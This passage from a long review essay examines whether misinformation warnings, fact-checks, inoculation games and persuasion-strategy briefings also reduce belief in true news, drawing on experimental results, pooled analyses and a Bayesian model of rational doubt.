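| Reassuring, news in general | −0.36 | +0.07 |
| Reassuring, Ukraine | +0.04 | −0.03 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The messages neither made people doubt true news nor protected them from false news, and the reassuring versions did no better than the conventional ones.

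This null result makes a large loss unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected. For the conventional message about news in general, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 points on true headlines to a gain of about 0.4. The largest loss in this range is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Clayton and colleagues had found a loss of 0.12 standard deviations, which falls within this range, so the two results can both be right.

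In an unplanned analysis, Hameleers and van der Meer then looked for effects that differed from person to person. They report that the conventional general warning lowered belief in true headlines by 1.26 points, but that figure is the prediction for someone whose trust in the media is zero. The estimated loss shrinks by 0.30 for each additional point of trust, so at the sample's average trust of 3.62 it is only about 0.17. For people with high trust, the same model predicts that the warning raises belief in true news. A warning about fake news could plausibly confirm the suspicions of people who already distrust the media, but an exploratory analysis after a null result is weak evidence for that.

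### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage in three countries

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). They compared three common responses to misinformation and tried to improve each one. They recruited 6,127 people: 2,008 in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page.

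Some posts were fact-checks. The existing style of fact-check emphasizes who made the false claim, as PolitiFact does by showing a politician's name and picture. Hoes and colleagues suspected that blaming a person or news outlet spreads distrust, so their alternative focused on the claim and whether it was correct.

Other posts gave media literacy tips. Some used the existing approach of teaching people to spot fake news, and others taught them to spot partisan bias instead. Biased reporting is more common than outright falsehood, and the researchers hoped that learning to recognize balanced reporting would also help people identify accurate news.

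The remaining posts were news coverage of misinformation. Coverage in the existing style describes the problem without saying how common it is, while the alternative added that misinformation is not widespread.

Participants then rated three true statements and two invented ones from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The table shows changes relative to the control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

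| Posts | US, false | US, true | Poland, false | Poland, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check, focus on the speaker (existing) | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check, focus on the claim (alternative) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on fake news (existing) | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on bias (alternative) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage without context (existing) | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
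| News coverage with context (alternative) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect on either kind of statement, although the estimates were mostly in the same direction. After seeing the results, Hoes and colleagues suggested two possible explanations: their Hong Kong sample was younger and perhaps already used to corrections, or political opinions there are unusually stable.

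The alternatives significantly lowered belief in true statements in five of six comparisons, while the existing styles did so in three of six. The tips on bias did worst because they lowered belief in true statements in both countries without a significant benefit in either. The ordinary tips on fake news caused no significant loss in either country, although the researchers had expected them to cause distrust.

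That does not prove the existing styles are safer. In almost every case, the difference between an existing style and its alternative was not significant, and the researchers had deliberately kept the differences between them small. More than a third of the American and Hong Kong participants, and 30% of the Polish ones, failed a question checking whether they had noticed what their posts were about, though the results were the same among those who passed. But a further statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that the existing and alternative styles did differ, so they can't be called equivalent either.

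Where belief in true statements fell significantly, it fell by 0.10 to 0.16 points on the four-point scale, close to the 0.12 points that Clayton and colleagues found five years earlier. The drop in belief in false statements varied much more. American fact-checks that focused on the speaker lowered belief in false statements more than three times as much as belief in true ones. American news coverage without context lowered both by about the same amount, and in Poland the same kind of coverage lowered belief only in true statements.

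The researchers also measured discernment by subtracting ratings of false statements from ratings of true ones, a method with the weaknesses that Higham and colleagues identified. Only the two kinds of American fact-check improved discernment. News coverage without context reduced it in Poland, and the other effects in the United States and Poland were not significant.

Participants also rated their trust in seven institutions, including the government, the traditional media, scientists and fact-checkers, on a scale from 1 to 7. People became a little less willing to call a true statement accurate, but most of the interventions did not change their trust in these institutions, either individually or on average. The harm therefore looks more limited than a general erosion of public trust, at least after one exposure.

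### How long do the effects last?

Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, and all the effects had disappeared. People no longer doubted the true statements more than the control group did, but they were also no longer more skeptical of the false ones.

Another experiment, reported in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021), tracked the effects of warnings about individual partisan headlines for two weeks. American participants saw 12 true headlines and three invented ones. They all learned that the invented headlines were "entirely made up and false", but at different times. One group saw the warning before each false headline and had to click through it to read the headline. Another group saw the warning underneath the headline. The last group rated the headline first and saw the warning on the next page, so their initial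 ratings show how believable the false headlines were without a warning.

At first, the advance warning greatly reduced belief in false headlines. On a five-point scale, people who saw it beforehand rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who had not yet seen a warning, and false headlines that did not suit their politics 0.73 points lower. The warning also removed any detectable tendency to believe false news because it favored one's own party.

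Two weeks later, the 418 people who completed both surveys saw the same false headlines without warnings. The group warned in advance now believed them about as much as the group corrected afterwards, and the partisan difference had also returned. At the end, participants sorted all the headlines into true and false. On average, they called 1.36 of the three invented headlines true, even though the researchers had told all the participants that those headlines were false.

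Ratings of the true headlines did not depend on when the warning came, and they did not change over the two weeks. This is mildly reassuring about specific warnings, because if they had lowered belief in true headlines at first and then worn off, the ratings should have risen by the second survey. But everyone received some kind of warning, so Grady and colleagues could not compare these ratings with those of people who had received none.

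A single warning therefore seems unlikely to do lasting good or harm. But people encounter warnings about misinformation repeatedly, in news reports, on social media and from politicians. Repetition might renew the doubt before it fades, or people might stop paying attention. Participants in these experiments received their warnings in one session, so the results do not show which happens.

### Does the loss matter?

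Researchers who worry about lower belief in true news point out that false news is rare. Hameleers cites an estimate that false information makes up less than 2% of what Americans read and watch. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* argues that a message that lowers belief in all news could therefore be as harmful as misinformation, or worse. Hoes and colleagues also warn that wide-reaching fact-checks and frequent coverage of misinformation may do more harm than good.

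If 2% of news is false, a reader meets 49 true items for each false one. American fact-checks that focused on the speaker lowered belief by 0.35 points for a false statement and 0.11 for a true one. If those changes applied to everything this reader saw, belief in true news would fall by about 15 times as much in total as belief in false news. For the two totals to match, the drop for each true item would have to be below 0.01 points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect.

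This argument is powerful, but it may be too broad. It would rule out almost any intervention with even a slight side effect, however well it worked against falsehoods, and no null result could refute it. It also has the same weakness as plain accuracy scores, which count every error as equally bad. The 2% estimate excludes blogs, chat groups and closed communities, so some people may encounter much more false information than that.

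The loss may also partly reflect how researchers measured it. Participants typically rated headlines within minutes of reading a warning, and they may have taken the warning as a hint about the test. That would have been a reasonable inference in the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, where six of the nine headlines were false. The mix of headlines cannot be the whole explanation, since van der Meer and colleagues found a loss using only true headlines, but their participants could not have known that every headline was true.

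Both experiments also left out the names of news outlets. Outside a survey, a reader who doubts a headline can check whether it comes from Reuters or an unfamiliar website, and a warning might even encourage people to check. Without the names, participants lacked one of the main ways a suspicious reader could decide to trust a true story. Hameleers adds that in everyday life more time and distraction separate warnings from news, which should make the effect smaller, but that constant repetition could make it larger.

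Field studies could help if they measure belief. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, by Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, reports two preregistered field studies, but they measure what people share, which is a poor guide to what they believe.

The claim about repeated exposure is the hardest to test and perhaps the most important. In presentation slides, Hoes (2026) argues that the more the news media emphasize misinformation, the harder it may become to know whom to trust. Her experiment with colleagues found little change in trust in institutions, but it used two posts on an imitation Facebook page, which are a poor model of years of alarming coverage. Some of that alarm may be avoidable. In earlier work that van der Meer and colleagues describe, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people saw disinformation as less threatening when a warning also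 explained that its dangers can be overestimated. Reducing alarm may not increase belief in true news, however. In the experiments above, people who got reassuring messages did not believe true news more than people who got no message.

The case against general warnings is fairly strong even if they lower belief in true news only a little, because their benefit is also small. In the 2017 experiment, a general warning lowered belief in each true headline by at least as much as in each false one, so it would probably do no net good even for a reader whose news was half false. Tagging individual false headlines is easier to defend, although someone has to check each headline first. A tag lowered belief in a false headline three to four times as much as a general warning did, and it did not lower belief in the true headlines around it.

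## Does training people to spot manipulation make them more accurate or only more suspicious?

Training probably makes people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, at least when the test resembles the training. Two large pooled analyses have reached opposite conclusions about whether it also makes people more suspicious of everything. In principle, training should do less harm than a general warning, because people who learn what manipulation looks like could doubt only the claims that show signs of it.

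### Inoculation games and videos

Much of this research concerns inoculation, named after a theory the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, and McGuire suggested that exposing people to a weakened argument would help them resist a stronger one later. Current versions expose people to manipulation techniques instead of particular arguments, in the hope that the resistance will carry over to new claims.

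In the browser game *Bad News*, the player produces fake news and has to attract followers without losing all credibility. At each step the player chooses which fabricated story to post, and two meters show the effect on followers and credibility. The player earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. Inoculation videos replace the role play with a short clip that explains a technique, such as emotionally manipulative language, and gives an example.

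To test a game, researchers usually ask people to rate true and fake posts before and after they play it. Control groups play Tetris or do nothing between the two ratings.

### What happened to belief in true posts

In the first papers evaluating the games, players rated fake posts as less reliable after playing than before, and the researchers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data from five of these papers, with 17,867 participants. In two of the papers, the original researchers had collected ratings of true posts but left them out of the main analysis or never mentioned them.

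The table shows four of the groups. Discrimination, another word for discernment, is measured by the area under the ROC curve. Response bias runs from −1 to +1, and a higher value means a greater tendency to answer "false".

| Game | Posts rated | People | Discrimination, before → after | Response bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News | 3 fake, 2 true and famous | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → +0.04 |
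| Bad News | 18 fake, 3 true and obscure | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | +0.07 → +0.24 |
| Tetris | The same 21 posts | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | +0.03 → +0.07 |
| Go Viral! | 3 fake, 3 true | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | +0.03 → +0.13 |

In the first row, the game seems to have worked, since players accepted fewer fake posts and went on accepting the true ones. But the true posts were about Donald Trump's plan for a wall on the Mexican border and the date of Brexit. Players already rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a 15-minute game was unlikely to make them doubt facts that had been in the news for months. The fake posts made claims that nobody could have read before, such as that a salary dispute was delaying the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*.

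(The response bias index still rose in the first row because, like c, it rises whenever people accept fewer false posts.)

The second row is a fairer test because its true posts were about as obscure as its fake ones. One true post was about the Super Bowl's overnight television ratings hitting a ten-year low. Players accepted fewer true posts as well as fewer fake ones, and did not reliably get better at telling them apart. People who played Tetris instead changed very little.

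Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled all the groups. Discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played an inoculation game and by 0.09 among people who didn't, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.61). The players shifted toward answering "false" by 0.57 standard deviations and the others by 0.16, a significant difference (p = 0.01).

This is fairly good evidence that the games made people more suspicious of posts like these, but weaker evidence that the games taught them nothing. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the true effect on discrimination could be anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of nearly 0.4.

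The suspicion also seems to wear off. In one experiment it was no longer detectable nine weeks after people played Bad News. People who played Go Viral! found true posts more manipulative straight after the game, but not a week later.

Researchers in India found a clear gain in discrimination after people played Bad News, but they had no control group and used different posts before and after the game, so the later posts may have been easier. In another experiment that Modirrousta-Galian worked on, which tested players on a larger set of true and fake items that had circulated online, Bad News changed neither discrimination nor response bias.

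### Two pooled analyses

Simchon and colleagues responded with a much larger dataset of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination without increasing response bias. In their main graph, as Stafford describes it, the ROC curve for trained people is closer to perfect performance along its whole length, which means that they make fewer mistakes than untrained people at any given level of suspicion.

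When people believe less false news but no more true news, c rises. If c did not change while discrimination improved, trained people must also have accepted more true news, which is more than inoculation's designers set out to achieve. Alternatively, c may have risen by too little for the analysis to detect.

The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through the control groups they share, and it covers 30 experiments with a stated total of 30,530 participants. Media literacy training and inoculation both made people stricter about calling an item true, but neither reliably improved their ability to tell true items from false ones.

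The table gives the main estimates. The last two columns apply them to the group in the earlier worked example.

| Intervention | People who received it | Change in d' | Change in c | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | 5,015 | +0.08 | +0.11 | 80% → 78% | 40% → 35% |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 80% → 77% | 40% → 36% |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 80% → 83% | 40% → 37% |

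These are small changes. If nine claims in ten were true, inoculation would lower this group's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

"No gain" is also a harsh summary of the media literacy result. The plausible range for the training's effect on d', −0.002 to +0.161, only just includes zero. The training may well have made people a little better at the task and a little more suspicious, as in the "some of each" row of the worked example.

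The financial incentives improved discrimination without any detectable shift toward doubt, even though they included no teaching about manipulation. Some of the errors in these tests probably come from a lack of effort, which lessons in manipulation techniques would not fix.

The preprint's summary also mentions that discrimination improved three to four weeks after the intervention, but training does not seem to be the reason. In the network meta-analysis's detailed results, the control groups improved too. They gained more than people with media literacy training did at three weeks, and more than inoculated people at four.

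### Why the two analyses disagree

Simchon and colleagues' results on inoculation differ less from those of the network meta-analysis than the two conclusions suggest. All of Simchon and colleagues' experiments tested inoculation, but only 729 of the 19,260 people in the network meta-analysis's main comparison were inoculated. (Its total of 30,530 comes from an extended analysis that added ratings from before the training and from weeks afterwards.) With so few inoculated people, the effect on d' could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.14, so a small gain is possible. The shift in c, with a range from 0.01 to 0.21, is barely distinguishable from zero.

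The preprint also lost many participants because of how it handled rating scales. To apply signal detection theory, it converted every rating to "true" or "false". The midpoint of a seven-point scale is neither, so the preprint treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Overall, it lost 28% of participants. All five papers in the 2023 reanalysis used seven-point scales. People who rate 21 posts without ever choosing a 4 are unusual, and perhaps unusually sure of their opinions, so the remaining participants may not have been representative.

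Stafford points out that all 33 experiments that Simchon and colleagues pooled come from the inoculation researchers' own extended group, so pooling them would not remove a flaw common to all of them. He suggests, without claiming to know of such a flaw, that the false test items might carry clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood. The Bad News experiments give some reason to worry about this, because the researchers usually wrote the fake posts themselves to display the techniques that the game teaches. Players who did well on such posts may have learned to recognize the techniques without getting any better at judging real news. Media literacy researchers more often used headlines that had really circulated.

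(Stafford also counts the three-country experiment by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation only makes people more suspicious. But they tested fact-checks, short tips and news coverage, so their results say little about games or videos.)

The ratio of true to false items could have made participants more suspicious. Someone judging 18 fake posts and three true ones may gradually learn that "false" is usually the right answer, a possibility Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raise. The ratio can't explain the whole effect, because Tetris players rated the same 21 posts and barely shifted, and because Go Viral! made people more suspicious with equal numbers of true and fake posts.

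Three true posts also give only a very rough measure of belief in true news, since each person can accept none, one, two or all of them. The preprint calculated d' and c for each participant separately, and with so few items those scores are mostly noise. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates individuals and groups together and so relies less on erratic individual scores. That should make a small gain easier to detect, but it is less clear why the choice of model would make a shift in response bias disappear.

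Inoculation probably improves discrimination a little on posts that display the techniques it teaches. Whether the improvement extends to ordinary headlines is much less certain, because the one experiment described above that used many real items found no effect of any kind.

More data will not show whether training also makes people doubt accurate content if studies measure only how people respond to misleading content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, more than twice as many as Simchon and colleagues had, but its two main outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it.

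Pfänder and Altay, who carried out the large study of how people judge news without any training, are working on an independent analysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, and registered their plan in December 2024. They will analyse the original ratings from each experiment separately and then pool the results. They also plan to test whether the effects differ for news that suits a person's politics. They too will drop midpoint answers, but they will keep the participant's other ratings.

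Pfänder and Altay do not appear to have published results yet. In their June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they listed 13 experiments and concluded that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions against misinformation improve discrimination or only make people more skeptical. None of the experiments tested an inoculation game. Most tested media literacy training, labels on headlines and similar measures. The finished analysis will therefore help with this dispute only if it adds inoculation studies.

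### A briefing drawn from real falsehoods

The designers of Bad News chose which techniques to teach. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its list from 214,646 claims that 236 fact-checking organizations examined between 2019 and 2024, in 51 languages. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o read every claim and note up to five persuasion tactics in it. Two of the researchers then merged the resulting 28,000 labels into 48 strategies, sorted into 13 groups.

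Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion were the most common groups of strategies, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. About a third of the claims distorted information, and 30% appealed to fear. Guo and colleagues also found a tight cluster of strategies that occurred together more often than chance would predict: conspiracy theories, fabricated information, and appeals to fear, group identity and people's existing commitments.

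The catalogue's percentages describe mostly false claims, which limits its use as a guide to truth. Fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims false and only 4% true. If 65% of false claims and 65% of true claims appealed to authority, spotting such an appeal would not help a reader judge whether a claim is true. Honest reporting often cites experts and officials, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that reputable newspapers also use loaded and polarizing language.

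Guo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wrote a short reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true, and they tested it separately from the catalogue. In July 2026 they randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings:

- no briefing
- a question prompting people to consider whether a claim is accurate
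- the reminder alone
- the strategies alone, meaning the 13 groups, how common each is and which occur together, with three practice claims and feedback
- the full briefing, which combined the strategies with the reminder

Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, which were about the same events.

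Belief in the true claims did not fall, with average ratings between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The researchers had registered a test of whether any change was small enough to ignore, which they defined as less than 0.3 standard deviations, and every briefing passed. That limit is generous. The general warning that Clayton and colleagues tested lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 standard deviations, which would also have passed. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could not have ruled out a loss of that size. Still, the best estimate from the near-identical averages is that there was no loss.

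The average benefit was small and uncertain. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39 after correction for multiple tests). The result was a little better on the measure that Higham and colleagues prefer, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, and it rose from 76% to 80% (p = 0.047, without correction).

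The gain came mostly from claims on unfamiliar topics. After rating each claim, participants reported how familiar they had been with its topic. On unfamiliar topics, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.80. On familiar topics, it made almost no difference (0.04 points). Guo and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, and the dependence on familiarity was statistically significant (p = 0.0004). Their sensible explanation is that people who know the facts can judge a claim directly, while others have to rely on how someone presents it.

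There are still reasons for caution. Participants reported which claims were familiar after the briefing, which may have affected their answers, so the claims counted as unfamiliar may differ between groups. About 15% of the people assigned to the two strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. Participants who received the full briefing also seldom referred to what they had learned, naming one of the strategies in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing.

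It is also unclear whether the lesson would work on falsehoods that people write. GPT-4o produced every false claim in the experiment, and people or news organizations produced the true ones, so participants may have been recognizing a language model's style. That skill would still be useful against AI-generated misinformation, but it would become less useful as models' writing changed.

### The same briefings given to language models

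Guo and colleagues gave the same five briefings to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had it answer as 50 simulated Americans. It rated 280 claims, 240 of them false, about events after its training data ended. The table shows how much more believable it rated the true claims than the false ones.

| Briefing | Gap between true and false claims, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy question | 0.77 |
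| Reminder alone | 1.00 |
| Strategies alone | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing widened the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as it did for people. The average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and the average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63.

Adding the reminder to the strategies seems to have raised the score by 0.45 points, but this is a difference score, which has the weakness that Higham and colleagues described. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.68 without a briefing and between 0.81 and 0.82 with the strategies, whether or not the reminder was included. GPT-4o-mini therefore ranked the claims equally well with or without the reminder, which only made it spread its ratings further apart.

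The reminder helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, tell true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues scored it on the 40 true claims and only those false claims for which it reported having no factual basis. Without a briefing, the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims was 0.88 points. With the strategies alone, the gap shrank to 0.44, because its average rating of the true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of the false ones did not fall. This is a tainted-truth effect, and the strategies gave no protection against false claims in return. With both the strategies and the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96 points, and Gemini's belief in true claims rose. The briefings ranked in the same order on the ROC measure, so Gemini's use of the rating scale does not explain the result.

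The models' reminder included extra advice to judge factual plausibility separately from style and to save skepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. That advice may account for some of the improvement. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor the human participants showed a detectable loss of belief in true claims when they received the strategies alone, so the harm may be limited to Gemini 2.5 Flash or models like it. However, Guo and colleagues cite an earlier trial with a similar pattern in people, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy.

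Guo and colleagues also tested whether their catalogue would help an attacker. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, some with no guidance and some with increasingly detailed information about the strategies, and simulated readers rated them. The guidance raised average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94 on the seven-point scale. Giving the readers the full briefing lowered believability by 0.60 points on average, which more than cancelled the attacker's advantage. But every claim in this test was false, so readers that had only become more suspicious of everything would have done just as well.

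## Why would a warning against falsehood also discredit the truth?

There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of doubt.

A warning may make people think deception is more common. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that what they hear is honest until something makes them suspicious. Hameleers suggests that a warning about fake news can trigger this suspicion, which people then apply to accurate news too.

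Alternatively, people may stop trusting one particular source. Someone who learns that an article contained errors, but not which ones, may discount everything in it.

Memory could also be responsible. As in the eyewitness experiments, people may reject any detail that might have come from a suspect text, including some they saw for themselves.

Finally, a warning may make people notice that someone is trying to influence them. Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) describes how consumers learn about sellers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with sales attempts. A caller's friendly greeting sounds different to someone who recognizes it as the start of a sales pitch. But anyone who treats friendliness as a reason for doubt will also doubt honest callers, who are friendly too.

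| Explanation | True claims that should lose credibility | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deception seems more common | Claims from any source, on any subject | Learning that deception is rare |
| Distrust of one source | Claims from that source only | Support from elsewhere |
| Confusion about where a detail came from | Details that people remember vaguely | A clear memory of the event |
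| Recognition of persuasive intent | Messages that seem meant to persuade, especially on subjects people care about | Distraction |

### When people expect persuasion

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. In the 17 experiments that measured opinions after the message, warned people had moved toward it less than unwarned people, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

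The effect depended heavily on whether people cared about the subject. To vary the stakes, some researchers told students that their university would introduce a new exam either immediately or years later. Across six experiments that varied personal stakes, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the stakes were high and by 0.01 when they were low. Szpitalak and Polczyk found a similar pattern in Poland, where an invalid warning harmed only the pupils who expected to sit the exam.

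Three of the 17 experiments also included a group that did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and these groups showed no significant resistance. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people normally use this time to think of arguments for their own side.

Wood and Quinn did not record whether the messages were true, and many were about policies or preferences. Argument strength is the closest substitute for truth. If a warning made people examine a message more carefully, weak arguments should lose more of their persuasive power than strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant effect of argument strength, so warned people may resist good arguments about as much as bad ones. But they had only 17 experiments and could easily have missed a difference.

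A warning does not always make people resist. In 20 experiments where researchers measured opinions between the warning and the message, warned people had moved *toward* the position they expected to hear, again by about 0.4 standard deviations. The shift was larger when people expected to hear from an expert, and it disappeared when researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people agree early so that they won't feel gullible if the message later persuades them. None of the other three explanations predicts this early shift.

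### When doubt is rational

Doubting true claims can also be the correct response to a warning. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source asserts it. An honest source asserts the claim only if it is true, while a manipulative one asserts it either way. Let m be the chance that the source is manipulative. If the claim is true, the listener will certainly hear it. If it is false, the listener will hear it only from a manipulative source, which has probability m. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in response to evidence, then gives:

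belief after hearing the claim = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × m) = 1 / (1 + m)

At m = 0.1, the listener should be 91% sure of the claim. A warning that raises m to 0.5 should lower that confidence to 67%. The drop is the same for true and false claims because the listener can't tell them apart.

If m really is 0.5, about 67 of every 100 claims the listener hears from such sources are true, and anyone who stayed 91% sure of each would be overconfident. The listener therefore makes no mistake in believing true claims less than before. The warning gave no information about which claims were false, so the only rational response was to doubt them all.

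Independent evidence can restore the lost belief. The table shows how the listener's belief changes after they find evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, or the reverse.

| What the listener has | Belief without the warning (m = 0.1) | Belief after the warning (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 91% | 67% |
| The claim and evidence for it | 98% | 89% |
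| The claim and evidence against it | 71% | 33% |

The warning leads the listener to reject a claim they would otherwise have kept believing despite the evidence against it. They still accept the claim that the evidence supports. A general warning should therefore do more good when people can check what they hear.

The warning also lowers belief in surprising claims more than in expected ones. If the listener already thought a claim was 90% likely, the warning lowers their final belief only from 99% to 95%. If they thought it was 10% likely, their final belief falls from 53% to 18%. This may be why people who played Bad News kept believing famous facts about Brexit and Donald Trump's wall but became more doubtful of obscure true posts.

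Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a more general version of this model. A person hears a report s and wants to know how likely some state of the world ω is:

belief in ω is proportional to [τ × σ(s|ω) + (1 − τ) × ρ(s|ω)] × p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the person's belief before the report, and σ(s|ω) is the chance of getting that report if the source works as described. ρ(s|ω) is the chance of getting it if the source works some other way, and τ is the person's trust in the description. In the example, τ is 1 − m, and a source that doesn't work as described makes the claim whether or not it is true.

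In this model, a report can reduce trust in its own source. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. The request is so unlikely to be genuine that it suggests a scam.

Almost any amount of doubt can look rational under the model if researchers choose m after seeing the results. To find out whether warned people doubt too much, researchers would have to measure m separately, perhaps by asking participants how likely a source is to deceive them, and then check whether belief fell by the amount the model predicts.

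### Telling the explanations apart

In the Bayesian model, m rises for one source when people distrust that source, and for all sources when they believe deception is common. The experiments fit both cases. A warning about the article on the C-SPAN speeches lowered the article's credibility but not the video's, while the general warning that van der Meer and colleagues tested lowered belief in unrelated true headlines. However, their headlines had no source names, so participants could not have limited their doubt to particular outlets. A better test would be to warn people about one newspaper and then measure their belief in stories from others.

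If warnings discredit the truth by making people overestimate how common deception is, then telling people that deception is rare should help. In the news experiments, reassuring messages did not raise belief in true headlines above that of the control groups. This is some evidence against the explanation, although participants may not have believed the reassurance.

Confusion about where a detail came from can't explain the news experiments, because participants had each headline in front of them as they rated it. It is a plausible explanation for the eyewitness results, where warned people lost only peripheral true details. But distrust of the source would also explain this pattern. A witness who clearly remembers a robber's gun has independent evidence of it, and such evidence restores belief in a claim even when the claim's source is distrusted.

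Only the explanation based on persuasive intent clearly predicts that people will resist more when they care about the subject. Wood and Quinn's results support the prediction for opinions, but the news experiments did not vary how much participants cared, so they can't show whether it also holds for belief in true headlines.

### When doubt is a mistake

An exaggerated warning leads people to doubt too much. If m is really 0.1 but a warning convinces people that it is 0.5, they will be only 67% sure of claims that are true 91% of the time. Someone who acts only on claims they are at least 75% sure of would then ignore all of these claims.

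Hameleers argues that public concern about false information is already out of proportion. In an international survey, 54% of people were concerned about it, even though it is rare. But people can reasonably worry about something rare if it is harmful enough.

Even an accurate warning can create too much doubt. Most people already know that some news is false, so a reminder gives them little reason to change their estimate of how much. If their belief falls anyway, the warning may only have made them think about deception more. This would explain why the effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States disappeared within a week. If the warning had taught people something new, they should have stayed doubtful for as long as they remembered it.

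If people don't normally consider deception, as truth-default theory holds, a reminder could help them estimate its likelihood more accurately. But the participants Pfänder and Altay studied already doubted true news more than they believed false news.

People may also apply a warning to the wrong sources. In one experiment in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a warning about source reputation, shown above a page of search results, lowered trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a scale point but had no significant effect on trust in misinformation, which was already low.

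The Bayesian model shows how this could happen. Suppose a warning doubles the odds that each source is manipulative. Belief in a claim then falls from 91% to 85% if the source was trusted (m = 0.1), but only from 53% to 51% if the source was distrusted (m = 0.9), because the listener already gave its claims almost no weight.

The person giving the warning may also be manipulative. Some politicians call accurate reporting "fake news" to discredit it. If a politician would make this accusation whether or not a report was accurate, the accusation should not change anyone's estimate of m. Yet Hameleers cites an experiment by Van Duyn and Collier in which politicians' talk of fake news lowered trust in real news and made people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

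People sometimes treat even a neutral label as a warning. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged news posts with images. Some participants saw labels on AI-generated images, which showed how an image was made, not whether the post was true. Both AI-generated and human-made images appeared with true and false claims.

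Participants who saw the labels believed fewer of the true claims with AI-generated images. They were also slightly worse at telling true from false overall, with a d' of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels (p = 0.046). They seem to have used the labels to judge whether claims were true. The labels had not simply made them more suspicious, since response bias did not change. Judging claims by such labels may be reasonable elsewhere, because news organizations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI-generated images, but it worked poorly in this experiment.

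The same participants believed more of the false claims that appeared with human-made images, which had no label.

### The implied-truth effect

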